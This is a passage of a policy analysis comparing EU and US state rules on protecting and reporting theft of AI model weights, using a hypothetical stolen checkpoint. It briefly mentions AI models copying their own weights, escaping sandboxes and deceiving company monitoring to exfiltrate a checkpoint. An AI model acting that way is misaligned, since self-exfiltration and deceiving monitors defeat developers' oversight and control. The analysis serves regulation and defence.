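The code's definition of insiders includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who get themselves hired, and AI models. It makes no exception for employees who work with weights, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out. ASL-3 therefore seems too narrow to be the whole security goal of a company that signs the code.

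| Aim | Main measures in the code |
|---|---|
| Know where every copy is | a secure register of all devices and places that store weights |
| Protect stored copies | encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys in a security chip |
| Protect weights in use | confidential computing, where appropriate |
| Limit access | approval only for the people and software that need it, rechecked at least every six months |
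| Slow down copying | limits on the output of interfaces that can reach the weights |
| Stop dishonest staff | background checks, training and periodic integrity tests |
| Stop a model from copying itself | sandboxes |
| Stop sabotage | checks of training data for signs of tampering |

The list leaves out two-party approval, one of the most effective measures in Larkfield's case. It also leaves out signed checkpoints, so its specific measure against sabotage would miss a direct edit to the weights. The code doesn't set a maximum output rate or a maximum number of people with access.

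Under the code, a model that copies its own weights counts as an insider threat. Sandboxes alone may not contain such a model, as OpenAI's July breach showed, so a developer also has to check what each sandbox can connect to.

A company may replace any of the listed measures with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also explain how far its security matches recognised guidance, such as RAND's study, which the code names as an example.

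The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, but it doesn't specify which abilities count. The exemption is sensible in principle, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But a model can be worse than a downloadable one on most tests and still be better at finding software flaws.

The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that already existed when the rules began to apply. It can therefore already act over a model released this autumn, but has to wait until August 2027 for one released in May 2025, such as Claude Opus 4. The EU postponed some of the Act in 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that delay concerns high-risk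 systems, a separate category based mostly on what a system is used for.

The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may find it harder to judge a developer's security than to fine the developer. The experts who led the drafting of the security chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to recruit much faster.

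### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, though Illinois delays this duty until 2028. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The laws set no minimum level of protection, so a developer that accurately described weak protection and kept to it would seem to comply.

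The table compares what happens after a "critical safety incident". It is based on the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services | the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
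| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same test |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | the same | the same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
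| Yearly outside audit | no | no | from 2028 |

Under all three laws, accessing, changing or copying weights without authorisation is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was broader. It listed unauthorised access to weights as a reportable event, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The event had to show an increased risk of critical harm (JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*), but the harm didn't need to have happened. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). The final version kept the 72-hour deadline but added the injury condition. New York therefore requires developers to report the same narrow set of thefts as California, but sooner.

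The part of California's SB 53 that protects whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident more widely than the reporting rules do. It also includes weight thefts that cause damage to or loss of property. But that definition only helps decide which employees the law protects, and doesn't affect what the company must report.

Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the penalties in the California and Illinois laws apply only to large developers. A small company with a very capable model could therefore ignore the deadline without risking a fine under either law.

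### Illinois's audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor may read the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, so at least one outsider would see passages like the caveats that Anthropic blacked out in its risk report. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

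The audit covers whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The auditor needs experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, but the law doesn't mention computer security specialists. A firm could therefore qualify without employing anyone who knows how to break into a checkpoint store. Larkfield would do well to choose an auditor that employs someone with that skill.

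### One stolen checkpoint under four sets of rules

Suppose that on Monday, 1 February 2027, Larkfield discovers that someone has copied a checkpoint of its best model. It doesn't know who did it, and nobody has been hurt. Larkfield sells the model in Europe and all three states, has signed the European code, and is large enough for every rule to apply.

| Rules | Must Larkfield report the copying? | To whom | By when |
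|---|---|---|---|
| European code | probably yes | the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 6 February |
| California SB 53 | no | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | no | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | no | – | – |

The European code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. It explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights, which it defines as access or transfer by the model itself or by anyone unauthorised. If Larkfield wanted to avoid reporting, its lawyers could argue that the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to property, and that the Act's definitions override the code's. This argument is not very convincing, because the code would then have had little reason to list exfiltration separately, and losing a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars might count as serious harm to property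 anyway.

The 24-hour rule in the American laws doesn't apply here, because it covers only incidents that already count as critical. Read literally, the laws wouldn't require Larkfield to file a report even if it learned that the thief was planning an attack with the model.

Larkfield might have had to report the incident if its own model had copied the checkpoint by deceiving the company's monitoring. All three states count such deception as a critical incident if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Larkfield would not have to report a criminal's theft of the same file. This difference is hard to justify, since the criminal may be more likely to do harm with the copy.

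Suppose that on 1 March, Larkfield learns that someone used the copy in an attack that killed a person. It must report the theft to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March, up to six weeks after it discovered the theft. This assumes that Larkfield can connect the attack to its model. A government that runs a stolen model in its own data centre might never cause an injury that anyone could trace to the theft.

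The public will therefore learn little about theft from the published statistics. California must publish anonymised information about critical incidents every year from 2027. If the first report lists no thefts of weights, this will mean only that the state hasn't reviewed a report of a theft that led to injury.

### No federal minimum

In 2025, members of Congress proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA) write a security playbook to help AI developers protect their technology from theft. The NSA knows more than any private company about how states attack, so its advice could be very useful, but a playbook is only guidance. The proposal did not lead to a general federal duty to protect weights. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Daily Herald).

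The federal government's June order to Anthropic about foreign nationals controlled who could use two models, without setting a standard for storing their weights.

For now, the state laws are becoming a substitute for a federal standard. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard. The endorsement is useful because it makes repeal less likely, but it also suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect the laws to burden it much. All three laws allow a developer to follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state finds that rule at least roughly as strict.

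### Should there be binding minimum standards?

Supporters of binding standards argue that companies' own frameworks are too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. The scores show that the frameworks contain little that anyone could enforce, but not that any company's weights are badly protected, because they cover risk management in general and measure what companies promise rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues also point out that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53.

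Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer promises to hire more security staff, at a cost of $72 million a year. It would save $71 million by breaking the promise and paying California's maximum fine of $1 million once a year, or the full $72 million by never making the promise. The European maximum is a much stronger deterrent, since a company with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of $300 million.

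Critics reply that detailed rules become outdated. A submission in the German Bundestag lobby register argued that the European code's expectations for protecting stored weights were too prescriptive and should depend more on risks and outcomes. Chuang and colleagues' attack on confidential computing supports this argument, because a law requiring that technology would have forced developers to pay for a protection with a known vulnerability. The European code handles the problem fairly well by letting companies substitute other measures, but the AI Office then needs enough experts to tell good substitutes from inadequate ones.

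The law can set standards for developers while limiting what they publish, which matters because published details help attackers. The American laws let developers redact whatever would endanger their cybersecurity, as long as they describe the kind of redaction and keep the original for five years. In Europe, the AI Office gets the full report, and only a summary is public.

However, giving regulators the details creates a new target. The AI Office can ask for a detailed description of a model's architecture, which a thief needs to run stolen weights, and it will hold reports on the defences of several developers. Larkfield should add its regulators and auditor to its map and rate the harm as high if someone copied their files. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the premises and take no copies, and other regulators could sensibly allow this too.

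The most serious objection is that companies can't match states without government help. RAND thinks developers will probably need it to reach SL5, so a law requiring SL5 tomorrow would in effect ban frontier models. The objection doesn't apply to a minimum of about SL3, which Europe's code already approaches and which companies can reach with their own money. Above that level, it would be fairer for governments to combine any new duty with the kinds of help RAND describes and warnings about attacks.

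Governments also need to know about thefts before they can help. If another developer stores its weights in the same rented data centre as Larkfield, an early confidential report could let that developer fix the same vulnerability. Removing the injury condition from the three state laws would make such reports compulsory. This would add very little burden for developers, because confirmed thefts of weights are rare.
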